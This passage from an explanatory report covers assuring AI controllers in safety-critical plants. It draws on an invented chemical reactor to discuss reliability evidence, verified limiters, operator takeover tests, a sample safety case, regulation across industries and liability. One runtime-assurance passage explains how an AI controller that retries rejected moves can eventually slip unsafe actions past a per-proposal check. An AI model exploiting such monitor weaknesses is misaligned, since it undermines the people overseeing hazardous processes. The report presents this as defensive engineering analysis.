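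Pooling also adds experience without making it more varied. After one year, thirty new reactors have been through only one summer, and none has coils more than a year old. A software fault that appears only with old coils would be present in all thirty without having appeared yet. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering, cites nuclear operating experience in which the main concern for common-cause failure is systematic software faults, which every identical copy shares. The established defence is to use differently designed systems, whose operating experience can't be pooled in this way.

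Engineers cannot safely carry over the old version's record to a new version, even when the new one is certainly more reliable. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2019) shows that using their beliefs about the old version as the starting point makes the predictions after testing too optimistic.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose engineers gave the old controller a 90 percent chance of being good, meaning one harmful action in 20 years, and a 10 percent chance of being bad, meaning two a year. The new version is the same in the good case, but in the bad case it makes only one harmful action every two years. Each version then runs for three years without a harmful action. A bad old controller would almost certainly have made one in that time, so the chance that it is bad drops to 0.03 percent. A bad new controller would get through three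 years without one 22 percent of the time, so the chance that it is bad is still 2.8 percent, about ninety times the old figure. The improvement made a bad controller harder to detect because it fails less often, yet one harmful action every two years is still five times the acceptable rate.

Discarding the old record altogether would be wasteful, though. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much of it could count for a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assumed 90 percent confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less. Only the driving conditions changed, and the paper leaves software updates for future work. An owner therefore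 can't apply the same ratio to a retrained controller, and should expect the old record to count for no more than it did in this example.

A repair after a failure is also a change. Restarting the count at zero leaves the failure out of the record, even though it seems strict. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives a cautious estimate of the probability that software will get through a set number of future uses without failing. The estimate approaches certainty as successes accumulate without a failure, but levels off lower when the record includes failures. The owner should therefore keep the failure in the evidence, along with an explanation of the repair.

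### What can replace operating time

Few owners can wait 30 years. The alternative is to prove a property of a much simpler program that sits between the AI and the valve.

Take a limiter for the peak of the reaction, with two rules. While the thermometer reads 81 °C or less, the AI may choose any opening of 50 percent or more. Above 81 °C, the limiter opens the valve fully, whatever the AI asks for. The proof needs four assumptions:

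- The thermometer is accurate to within 0.5 °C.
- Each percent of valve opening removes at least 0.094 °C per two-minute step, the lowest value at which the owner allows a new batch.
- The reaction adds at most 8 °C per step while the contents are below 85 °C.
- The valve reaches the commanded position promptly.

If the thermometer reads 81 °C or less, the contents are at 81.5 °C at most. In the next step the reaction adds up to 8 degrees and the cooling removes at least 0.094 × 50 = 4.7 degrees, so the contents reach 84.8 °C at most. If the thermometer reads more than 81 °C, the fully open valve removes at least 9.4 degrees, which is more than the reaction can add, so the contents cool. A tank that starts below 84.8 °C therefore never goes above it.

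The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it would hold even if the AI sent random numbers. A proof for a real reactor would use the full heat balance and also cover the time between readings, but the reasoning would be similar.

Safety now depends on the assumptions. If the thermometer reads 3 degrees low, the contents could be at 84 °C when the limiter still lets the AI choose 50 percent. They could then pass 87 °C, where the assumption about the reaction's heat no longer applies. The engineers have to produce evidence for each assumption, such as calibration records, laboratory heat measurements and valve tests. They can gather most of this in weeks.

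In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted program watches a capable but unproven controller and switches to a verified fallback before the process reaches a state from which the fallback can't recover. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fallback only has to be a simple, verified way of keeping or restoring safety, even if it does the AI's job less well. For example, fully opening a cooling valve stops the overheating, though it may spoil the batch.

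The drawback is that the AI can only work where the fallback could still rescue the process. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) try to enlarge this region by choosing among several fallbacks according to the conditions. They designed the method for mobile robots and report that it stayed safe when they injected faults. They also note that safety filters, which correct the AI's actions without handing over control, can make a system chatter (jump rapidly between actions).

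Switching can cause something similar on the reactor. The limiter opens the valve at 81.1 °C, the tank cools to about 77 °C, the AI closes the valve again, and the cycle repeats. To prevent this, the limiter could return control only after ten minutes of steady readings.

The main attraction of runtime assurance is that the owner may be able to update the AI without repeating the whole safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft paper by Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), proves that this is possible under certain conditions. The AI must have no other route to the equipment, the fallback must have its own safety proof, and the check must certify the whole set of permitted actions at once. The limiter meets the last condition because it sets the permitted range at 50 percent and above, whatever the AI proposes.

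A check that judges each proposal separately is weaker than its error rate suggests. Suppose it wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe moves, and the AI tries another move after each rejection. If the errors are independent and every move it tries is unsafe, the chance that one gets through is 40 percent after ten attempts and 92 percent after fifty. This many attempts is plausible, since some controllers compare thousands of possible moves in every cycle.

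Wan and colleagues also prove that if two states of the plant produce the same readings but require different actions, no check based on those readings can be both reliable and useful. Suppose the thermometer reads 80 °C, and the check allows a 50 percent opening nine times out of ten when the reading is right. It will allow the same opening just as often when the contents are really at 90 °C, because it receives the same reading. A better algorithm would not solve this problem, but a second thermometer would help by providing more information.

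The guarantee also covers only the hazard that the proof addresses. The limiter prevents overheating, but an updated AI could still overcool the tank and let unreacted ingredients build up, so a new version needs the other tests again.

Independent protection can also shorten the failure-free operation required, as the extra safeguard in the layer calculation does by reducing it from 30 years to 3. However, engineers need evidence that the safeguard is independent. In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call it unrealistic to assume that separately designed channels fail independently. They add that using different designs makes a system more dependable but doesn't make its dependability easier to assess. Engineers should therefore also test the AI, limiter and SIS together, with faults that could affect all three, such as a power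 dip or a wrong calibration.

### Testing operators' takeover

An owner who counts on the operator to take over from the AI also has to test whether the operator can. Research suggests that people take over less well after long periods of smooth automation, so the test should involve the plant's own operators after months of ordinary work with the AI, not right after a training course.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC list questions that are well suited to measurement: how the operator or the AI recognises that a person needs to step in, how control passes between them, and when and how it may return to the AI. A simulator test could start in the middle of a batch, while a second batch also needs attention. The instructor introduces the cause of the problem, such as a false thermometer reading, along with every alarm it would trigger. Boeing's tests of MCAS left out the alarms that a real fault would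 have triggered. Timing starts when the fault is introduced, rather than at the first alarm, and stops when the affected batch begins to cool.

The owner should count how many runs exceed the 8-minute process safety time, because the average can be good even when a few runs take 10 minutes.

In some runs, the AI should do something unusual but correct, with no fault present. Otherwise, an operator who always switches the AI off would get a perfect score.

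If operators succeed in all of 30 runs with a fault, the upper bound on their failure probability is 3/30, or 10 percent, the figure used in the layer calculation. If they fail in 3 of the 30, the bound rises to about 24 percent. Supporting a claim of one failure in 100 would take about 300 runs without a failure. Thirty runs by the same two people are also weak evidence about the rest of the staff, so the tests should include every shift.

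The test should continue until the operator has returned control to the AI. At that point a valve may be fully open while the AI's last plan assumed it was 50 percent open, and the operator must know whether the original fault is gone. The owner should repeat the tests every year and after any update that changes how the AI behaves or what the screens show.

If operators fail, the owner has to give them more time or stop counting them as a safeguard.

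### A one-page safety case for the reactor

All the details in this example are invented.

**Claim.** With recipe A, software version 4 and the current valve limits, the AI's control of the cooling valve causes at most one explosion in 100,000 years of operation.

The argument is that the AI produces at most one harmful output a year, the limiter fails to stop one in ten of these, and the safety instrumented system (SIS) and the relief system each fail one time in a hundred when needed.

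1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

The calculation doesn't count the operator. Any change to the software, recipe, sensors or limits reopens the case.

**Evidence.**

| Part of the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI: at most one harmful output a year | Three identical reactors each ran version 4 in closed loop for a year, with no harmful output, blocked or not. The AI also passed 300 simulated faults. |
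| Limiter: fails at most one time in ten | A proof shows that the contents stay below 85 °C. Hardware tests covered both rules, and the limiter has its own thermometer. |
| SIS: fails at most one time in a hundred | The SIS has its own thermometer and valve connection. Failure data for its parts and yearly tests support the figure. |
| Relief system: fails at most one time in a hundred | Engineers sized it from heat tests of recipe A and inspect it every year. |
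| Operator: not counted | Operators took over in time in 27 of 30 simulator runs. |

**Known gaps.**

- The result only just meets the target, so an error in any figure could push the risk above it.
- The three reactors ran during the same year, which had a mild summer. Nobody has seen version 4 work with very warm cooling water.
- The limiter's proof assumes that the reaction adds at most 8 °C in two minutes. A contaminated ingredient could exceed that, and the plant doesn't test every delivery.
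- One contractor calibrates the thermometers of the AI, the limiter and the SIS with the same instrument. Until a second contractor has checked them, the AI may control the valve only in the quiet stage.

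## What regulators require in each industry

A safety case like the one for the reactor needs a reviewer who can reject it. The industry determines who that reviewer is and what they can require. A plant owner must obey laws and licence conditions. Guidance explains what a regulator expects, but an owner can usually comply with the law in another way. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law, licence or contract requires it. Most of what regulators have written specifically about AI in process control is guidance, and much of it is still in draft.

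Older rules also apply to AI, so the FDA can act without a rule specific to it. According to Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, the FDA's April 2026 warning letter about AI-written specifications cited a general regulation on the quality unit, the department that approves or rejects a company's products and procedures.

### Medicines in Europe

EU law requires drug makers to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and inspectors use an EU guide to interpret that duty. In July 2025, the EU and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, published a draft addition to the guide, *Annex 22*, for consultation. It drew about 1,300 comments and was still a draft in early November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Medicines Agency's *Final Minutes*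 (2026), from a June meeting at the agency, give early 2027 as the planned publication date for the final version.

The draft covers models that learned their function from data and have a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these critical uses, it allows only models that are static, meaning they don't change during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. Continuously learning models, generative AI and language models "should not be used" for these uses.

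Suppose the reactor makes a drug ingredient whose purity depends on temperature. A frozen neural network could still control the valve, because the draft doesn't exclude closed-loop control. A controller that chooses each action from thousands of randomly sampled candidates, like the one Luo and colleagues tested in commercial buildings, might respond differently to the same readings, so its engineers would have to fix the random sequence. The draft excludes a network that learns after every batch. Offline retraining is possible, because the draft treats a new version as a change that the company must document and evaluate. If the company decides not to retest, it must fully justify that decision.

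The controller that re-estimates one parameter, b̂, is harder to classify. It adapts during use, which the draft rules out for critical applications. But the draft applies only to models that gained their function from data "rather than being explicitly programmed", and engineers wrote this controller's update law, so it may not be covered. The draft also doesn't distinguish between one value changing within tested bounds and thousands of weights changing overnight. An owner can reasonably argue that the plant runs a series of static models under change control if an engineer approves each new b̂ between batches, but the argument is weaker if b̂ changes during a batch.

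When a model gives advice and a person makes the decision, the draft lets the company test the model less. The company must then write the operator's responsibility into the description of the model's use, monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process", and keep records. Depending on the risk, a person may have to review or test every output. By requiring companies to show that the approval step works, the draft addresses approval out of habit more directly than anything from the other regulators.

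Reviewing every output may not be enough to catch an AI's errors. The column in Pharmaceutical Online, by a compliance consultant, describes an AI that rated the seriousness of quality incidents at a drug company, with the quality team approving each rating. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the company also used it at a packaging site. The model relied on words such as "sterile", which were missing there, so it rated every incident low or medium, although some should have been high. Each rating looked plausible to the person approving it, and the error became visible only when someone compared several months of ratings by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before using the tool at any site it hasn't been trained on. A new recipe on the reactor would call for the same change and assessment.

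Two other clauses would be hard to meet for a process controller. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company needs to know how well its operators perform now. Drapeau writes that most organisations have never measured this. The test data must also include rare variations, but the draft advises against generated test data and requires a full justification for any use of it. On the reactor, the most important rare variation is a cooling failure at the peak, which nobody would cause deliberately to collect test data. The clause gives generative AI as its example, so inspectors might well accept a physical simulator that reproduces past upsets, but the owner should expect to justify using it.

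Regulators may drop the exclusion of adaptive models. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page describes a workshop that the agency held on June 30 and July 1, 2026, after responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing technologies such as generative AI. The first topic in EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) was how regulators might allow adaptive and probabilistic models, with a speaker from the European drug industry's association. The agency asked experts how to validate such models, how guardrails stay effective as the model changes, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

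The reactor's limiter would be a good answer to the second question, since its proof holds whatever the AI requests. A guardrail that is itself a trained model would be a weaker answer, because it can go out of date along with the model it checks. Drapeau reads the workshop as a sign that the agency is reconsidering its position, but says this is only an inference. An owner who installs a continuously learning controller in a critical step now is taking a risk, because the text they are relying on has not been published.

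Part of the framework is already stricter for veterinary medicines. Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers* explains that manufacturing requirements that used to be guidance, including those on computerised systems, have been directly applicable EU law since July 16, 2026.

### Medicines in the United States

The binding US rule on control during drug production, 21 CFR 211.110, requires manufacturers to monitor and test in-process materials and their quality units to approve or reject them. The FDA's *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110* (2025) addresses how AI fits into this rule, in a nonbinding draft that covers process models in general. The FDA's *Recently Issued Guidance Documents* page still listed it as a draft in mid-2026, alongside the draft on the credibility of AI models.

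The draft can accommodate closed-loop control. Minor adjustments to equipment don't normally need separate approval if they stay within limits that the company has justified scientifically and the quality unit has approved in advance, and if the quality unit reviews the production data before it releases or rejects the batch. The draft doesn't distinguish between adjustments made by an operator and those made by a program. The owner's evidence would therefore concern the limits, and a range for the cooling valve that suits only part of the batch would not meet the requirement for scientific justification.

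The FDA objects to relying on a model alone. Some companies wanted to use a model to predict that a powder is evenly mixed, without testing or examining the powder. The agency replied that it had not seen a process model for which the assumptions would stay valid during routine production and the manufacturer could detect when one failed. It gives the example of a model that assumes uniform mixing. If powder cakes on the mixer wall, mixing is no longer uniform, but the model still predicts an even blend because it doesn't account for caking.

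The reactor's adaptive controller had the same weakness when it adjusted b̂ to fit a thermometer that read too low.

Eglovitch (2025) reports in *Advanced manufacturing* that three industry groups objected to the draft. PhRMA, which represents large drug companies, argued that it contradicts international guidelines that credit process models with "superior assurance of product quality". BIO, the biotechnology association, asked for an approach that varies with the risk. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, warned that such a strict exclusion could hold back new control methods well beyond continuous manufacturing.

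BIO has a point, since a model of a slow and well-understood step may deserve more trust than a model of powder mixing. But none of the objections Eglovitch quotes includes an example of a model that detects when its own assumptions fail, which the agency said it was missing. The exclusion is also narrower than the objections suggest, because companies may measure something related instead of the material itself. For example, the temperature at a dryer's outlet indicates how moist the powder is. On the reactor, the temperature of the cooling water leaving the coils could serve the same purpose.

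In practice, the FDA approves models as part of a wider control strategy. Of the 15 approved applications in the FDA staff study that Eglovitch described in 2026, 11 involved continuous manufacturing and four involved batch manufacturing, including one with a model for feeding a cell culture. FDA staff sometimes built their own models from a company's experimental data to check its claims.

The FDA has raised more questions about adaptive models than it has answered. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Manufacturing* (2023), a discussion paper without legal force, noted that companies normally update their models through change control, which continuous learning doesn't fit. It left open when a learning model becomes an "established condition" (a part of the approved process whose changes a company may have to report), which updates need reporting, and how to show that a drug is still the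 same after the AI has altered the manufacturing conditions. The credibility draft's provisions on maintaining a model cover some of these questions. They don't forbid continuous learning, so a company could in principle submit a controller to the FDA that the European draft excludes.

### Nuclear power

Under 10 CFR 50.54, a binding U.S. regulation, a nuclear company may let only licensed operators manipulate a reactor's controls, meaning the equipment that directly affects its reactivity or power level. A licensed operator must be present at the controls whenever the reactor runs. Anyone using other equipment that may affect the power level needs that operator's knowledge and consent.

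These paragraphs were written with human operators in mind. They don't prohibit automatic control, and many reactors have long had systems that move control rods automatically under a licensed operator's supervision. An advisory AI fits the rule easily because a licensed person still acts. Closed-loop AI fits if it is treated as another automatic system that the operator supervises. If an AI indirectly changes the reactor's power, for example by adjusting feedwater flow, the rule doesn't specify whether the operator must consent to each move or can consent to a whole shift of moves. A plant with nobody at the controls would need an exemption or a different rule.

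A second binding rule, 10 CFR 50.59, governs changes. The company must ask, among other things, whether a change would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or of a malfunction in equipment important to safety, or would make a new type of accident possible. If so, it needs the NRC's approval first. The test depends on consequences, so it applies to a change of control role as much as to new hardware. Presumably a company could evaluate the whole permitted range of an adaptive parameter once, but it would struggle to do that for a network that learns continuously. Both rules may change, because a May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 2026. An applicant should therefore check the current wording.

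The NRC has also checked whether its rules suit AI. According to the NRC, the assessment it published in October 2024 covered its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found the framework generally sufficient. Dennis adds that it identified potential gaps in 71 of those guides, which is up to one in seven. They fall into eight categories:

- implied manual actions
- special computations
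- tests before and during start-up, where a programme may leave AI out
- habitability when a plant runs autonomously
- periodic tests and monitoring, with the reports on them
- critical software
- support for radiation safety
- other matters, namely training and human factors

Dennis's slides don't define "implied manual actions", but the term most naturally means steps that a guide assumes a person will perform. Suppose a guide calls for comparing two instruments and responding if they disagree. If an AI makes the comparison, the plant may satisfy the guide's wording but lose whatever else a person would have noticed at the panel. The guide wouldn't mention that purpose, because it was written on the assumption that a person would do the step. This gap matters most in the move from advice to closed-loop control, which removes a person from steps that other safeguards may rely on without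 stating it.

The category on habitability probably has a similar origin, since guidance on keeping a control room fit for people assumes that people are in it. The category on periodic testing matters for adaptive control, because a test interval that suits a relay may be far too long for a controller whose parameters change every week.

The study recommended new guidance on data quality, systematic testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of computations. In September 2025 an NRC working group compared nine ways to provide it. Dennis reports that the group preferred five forms of guidance, from a desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI. The four least preferred options included new rulemaking and relying on standards from professional societies, which the assessment found don't readily address the gaps. Each technical area would choose the form that suits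 it, so AI-specific guidance will probably arrive piecemeal and without the force of law. Meanwhile, Dennis recommends that applicants talk to the NRC before applying, which has helped in earlier cases.

The NRC now uses the term "super intelligence (SI)" instead of AI on its page on the subject, updated on November 5, 2026, even for software that sorts event reports. The new name doesn't change any requirement. The NRC also applies it to the 2024 principles it wrote with the Canadian and British regulators, although the title of that document still refers to artificial intelligence. Anyone searching for these documents therefore needs both terms.

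### Machinery and the EU AI Act

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, contains the plainest binding rule on adaptation. Manufacturers can certify many machines themselves, but safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The same applies to a self-evolving safety system that is built into a machine and not sold separately.

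The rule applies to safety functions, meaning those whose failure raises the risk of injury. An AI that stops a packaging machine when a hand is near the blade qualifies, but one that optimises the machine's speed doesn't. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a network that was trained before sale and hasn't changed since, so a cautious manufacturer would ask the notified body early.

The regulation also limits what a machine may change through learning. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its users may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A self-evolving machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, allow correction at any time, and record data on its safety-related decisions. The reactor procedure similarly let b̂ move within bounds while the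 safety limits stayed locked.

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical plants aren't on the list. A controller on a district heating boiler may therefore be high-risk while the same software on the cooled chemical reactor is not, unless the reactor's software counts as a safety component of a product covered by another EU law.

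The Act leaves unclear whether an AI controller is a safety component. Its definition includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, which would cover an AI that can overheat a boiler. But the explanatory text on infrastructure describes safety components as those that protect the system but aren't needed for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. An AI that runs the boiler every day hardly fits that description.

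The Act exempts an AI in a listed use from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. This is the closest the Act comes to grading systems as advisory, closed loop or adaptive, and it is similar to the FDA's idea of model influence. An advisory AI whose suggestions operators really check might qualify, but its owner would have to show that the advice makes little difference.

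The Act is more precise about adaptation. A substantial modification to a high-risk system normally requires a new assessment. But if a system continues to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial when its provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The bounds on b̂ would fit this rule well. For continuous learning in a large network, the provider would have to describe in advance changes that nobody can list individually. The Act also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning. This problem arises when a controller works so well that its records contain few emergencies.

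None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because a 2026 amending law, the Omnibus, postponed them. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. During the negotiations, lawmakers disagreed about whether AI in machinery should follow the AI Act directly or only through machinery law, so a manufacturer should check the amended text before planning for either.

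### Chemical plants

Process plants have the most detailed standards for automatic protection, though these were written for conventional equipment. IEC 61511 applies the general standard, IEC 61508, to the process industries. Both are voluntary, but American law requires owners of plants with listed hazardous chemicals to document that their equipment follows generally accepted good engineering practice, and following IEC 61511 is a common way to show that.

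The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software, and against software that reconfigures itself while running, at the three highest of its four safety integrity levels. These recommendations cover particular techniques, and a designer can depart from them if they give reasons. Still, they show that a safety function that learns would be far from accepted practice. The draft Annex 22 treats adaptation in much the same way.

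IEC 61511 is more specific about the ordinary control system, where the reactor's AI runs. An owner who hasn't built that system to the safety standard may not claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years, or claim that a protective layer within the system reduces risk more than tenfold. In the layer calculation, the closed loop without an extra safeguard needed an AI with at most one harmful output in ten years. That is almost exactly the best rate the standard allows an owner to claim, however good the test record. The one-page safety case credited the limiter with stopping nine harmful outputs in ten, which is also the most the standard allows. An owner who wants to claim more for the limiter has to build it as part of a safety instrumented system.

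The caps are attractive because they are the same whether or not the controller is an AI, so the approver doesn't have to argue about how reliable a neural network might be.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, tries to connect AI with these standards. It sorts uses by how the AI relates to the safety function: inside it, used only to develop it, outside it but able to affect it, or fully separated from it. The reactor's AI is outside the safety function but can affect it, because poor control triggers the shutdown more often. The report also sorts AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it fully, only with additional methods, or not at all. It contains no requirements, and ISO and IEC have been working on a specification, TS 22440, to supply them.

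In an American plant, the rule most likely to apply to a change in the AI's control role is the management-of-change requirement in 29 CFR 1910.119, in force since 1992. The owner of a covered plant must have a written procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before a change, the owner must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. The owner must also tell affected staff about the change and train them before the process restarts. Connecting the AI to a valve is clearly a change under this rule, and shortening the time an operator has to reject the AI's move should be treated as one too.

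It is less clear whether an adaptive controller's own updates count as changes. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which satisfies the existing design specification. If the owner has approved a range for b̂ in that specification, a new value within the range looks like a replacement in kind, while widening the range would be a change. For a continuously learning network, the owner could call the learning method the specification and never report a change again. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, but its text doesn't address equipment that alters itself.

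The rule also covers only listed substances above set quantities and large amounts of flammable materials, but a mixture of unlisted ingredients can still have a runaway reaction, as the sugar at Louisville did. In the EU, the Seveso III Directive similarly requires owners of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to review their safety documents before a modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards, but neither law mentions control roles.

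### Offshore drilling and power grids

Norway's offshore rules set goals and let the company choose how to meet them. They require a process safety system that can work independently of other systems, and control-room equipment that limits the chance of human error. The regulator, Havtil, recommends standards such as IEC 61508 in non-binding guidelines. A company that uses another method must be able to document that it meets the regulations. It can cite the NORCE drilling research that Havtil published as support, but that research doesn't add requirements.

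This approach can be applied to any control role, because the company must show that its safeguards suit the hazard, whether or not a driller is in the loop. However, two companies can submit quite different evidence for the same AI, and the regulator has no stated threshold to compare them against.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the power grid, which become mandatory in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. The standards require certified operators in the control rooms that run the grid in real time. As in nuclear plants, this requirement has never prevented automatic control, and for decades automatic systems have adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds.

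NERC's cybersecurity standards apply to a computer system if its loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. They can therefore cover an AI that only advises, if operators rely on it in real time, but usually would not cover one that forecasts tomorrow's demand. The test is sensible because operators have little time to check advice they must follow within minutes.

For the more important control systems, the owner has to keep a record of installed software and authorise changes to it. An engineer could argue that new weights in an existing model don't change the recorded software, and an AI that retrains itself nightly might then never trigger the authorisation procedure. An owner can prevent this by recording the model version as software.

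### The industries compared

| Industry | Binding | Draft, guidance or standard | From advice to closed loop | From closed loop to adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, EU | GMP legislation | Draft Annex 22 | The option of less testing in exchange for a monitored reviewer ends | Draft excludes continuous learning from critical uses |
| Medicines, US | 21 CFR part 211 | FDA drafts on process control and AI credibility | Limits need approval in advance, and a model needs measurements beside it | Reassessment if performance changes; reporting of automatic updates unsettled |
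| Nuclear, US | Licensed operators at the controls; test for changes | Principles from three regulators; further AI guidance under discussion | Operator's consent and the test for changes apply | Test for changes applies, without a method for continuous learning |
| Machinery, EU | Machinery Regulation, from January 20, 2027 | Technical standards | Depends on whether the AI performs a safety function | Independent assessment for self-evolving safety functions |
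| Energy and water supply, EU | AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2, 2027 | Technical standards | Advice with little influence may be exempt | No new assessment for changes determined in advance |
| Chemical plants, US | Management of change at covered sites | IEC 61508 and 61511, ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Review before the change | Unclear whether an automatic update is a change |
| Offshore, Norway | Independent process safety system | Havtil's guidelines | Company must justify its safeguards | The same, with no separate rule |
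| Power grid, US | NERC standards | None considered here | Depends on the effect within 15 minutes | Unclear whether new weights count as new software |

Requirements tend to get stricter as AI takes on more control, but mostly indirectly, because the binding rules depend on whether a function protects people, whether a change raises a risk or whether a licensed person is present. Only the draft Annex 22, which isn't in force, varies the testing according to whether a person makes the decision.

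Changes like the shrinking timeout on the reactor can go unreviewed. The draft Annex 22 would cover that change, because it puts the whole process under change control along with the model. The American rules for nuclear and covered chemical plants should cover it too, provided someone recognises that a new setting counts as a change.

The rules differ most on adaptive control. One draft excludes controllers that learn continuously from critical uses. Under the Machinery Regulation, such a controller can go to an outside assessor, and under the AI Act it could pass if its provider described the changes beforehand. In an American chemical plant, there might be no specific rule for it. Some of this variation reflects real differences between industries, since a machine builder sells thousands of identical products and a chemical company runs one reactor. But the hazard of an explosion doesn't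 explain why the reactor should have the least specific rule of the four.

Ordinary control also gets little coverage. The machinery rule on self-evolving components and much of IEC 61508 concern safety functions, but the AI on the cooling valve is used for product quality. It can still start a sequence that ends in an explosion. IEC 61511 addresses this by limiting how much credit an owner may take for the ordinary control system, and none of the AI-specific texts has an equivalent limit.

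Regulators differ in how much they require of operators. Nuclear operators must pass regular requalification tests, including on simulators, and grid operators need certificates. The American chemical rule requires refresher training at least every three years. None of these requirements specifically measures whether a person notices bad advice from an AI after months of good advice. The draft Annex 22 comes closest, since it would have companies monitor the reviewer's consistency. But a reviewer could be consistent by approving everything, so companies would also have to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

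## Who answers when a control action causes harm

Regulators decide what an owner must show before an AI may move a cooling valve. If the AI's action still injures someone, one party may have been able to prevent the injury, another may owe an explanation and a third may have to pay compensation.

Suppose a deposit has been growing on the AI's thermometer for an hour, and the thermometer now reads 6 °C low. Near the peak of the reaction, the cooling valve should be 60 percent open, but the AI opens it only 45 percent. The safety instrumented system (SIS), which has its own thermometer, opens the cooling fully at 95 °C. By then the pressure has lifted the relief valve, and hot vapour burns two people in the yard. The plant owner employs one of them, a technician, but not the other, a lorry driver.

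### The owner, the developer, no one or the operator

The traditional answer is that the plant owner is responsible for both injuries, whatever it delegated. The owner chose the AI, earns the savings, controls the site and can buy insurance. If it could shed its duties by buying software, it would have a reason not to examine the software closely. British law long ago rejected the idea that an owner could shed its duties by delegating them to a person. In *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1937), a mine owner had left safety to a qualified manager, and the House of Lords held that the owner still owed its miners a safe system of work.

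But an owner may be unable to prevent an error that began in the vendor's training data. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that responsibility should follow each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. They write about banks, online platforms and data protection, but the same problem arises with the reactor. Neither company could predict the accident alone if only the developer knew that its controller copes badly with a slowly drifting sensor and only the owner knew that this recipe leaves deposits on thermometers.

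Reed and colleagues would still hold the regulated company primarily responsible. Microsoft, which sells AI to such companies, funded the work and benefits from this conclusion, though not from the one about developers.

Hnatushenko, Khomenko and colleagues propose a more definite rule in *Governance, Accountability, and Regulatory Compliance of AI-Driven Autonomous Drilling Control Systems*. The drilling company would be responsible for safe limits, an emergency stop and a fallback plan, the vendor for training data and simulator tests, and the integrator for reliable sensor data and clear handovers. A court would presume that the vendor or integrator was liable if the AI caused harm inside its documented operating envelope, and that the drilling company was liable if the AI caused harm outside it. Evidence could rebut either presumption.

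The rule would encourage vendors to state their envelopes clearly, but also to make them narrow. If the reactor AI's envelope requires a thermometer accurate to 0.5 °C, the plant left the envelope soon after the deposit started to grow, and the presumption falls on the owner even though nothing on the screen showed that the plant had left it. Owners should accept such a condition only if they can check it while the plant is running.

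Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. In his account, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. A manual describes what a machine will do, so someone who uses the machine as described takes over control and responsibility. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that changes its own rules in use no longer has a fixed description.

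Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but it couldn't have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic.

The argument works best for a large network that learns without bounds, and less well for the reactor's single adaptive parameter, whose whole range an engineer can test in advance. People can also answer for releasing a machine whose behaviour they can't predict. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

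A gap does remain when everyone took reasonable care, for instance if a contaminant that no available test can detect sets off the reaction. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case, but the driver still has medical bills. Matthias observes that societies already spread the cost of faultless accidents through taxation and insurance.

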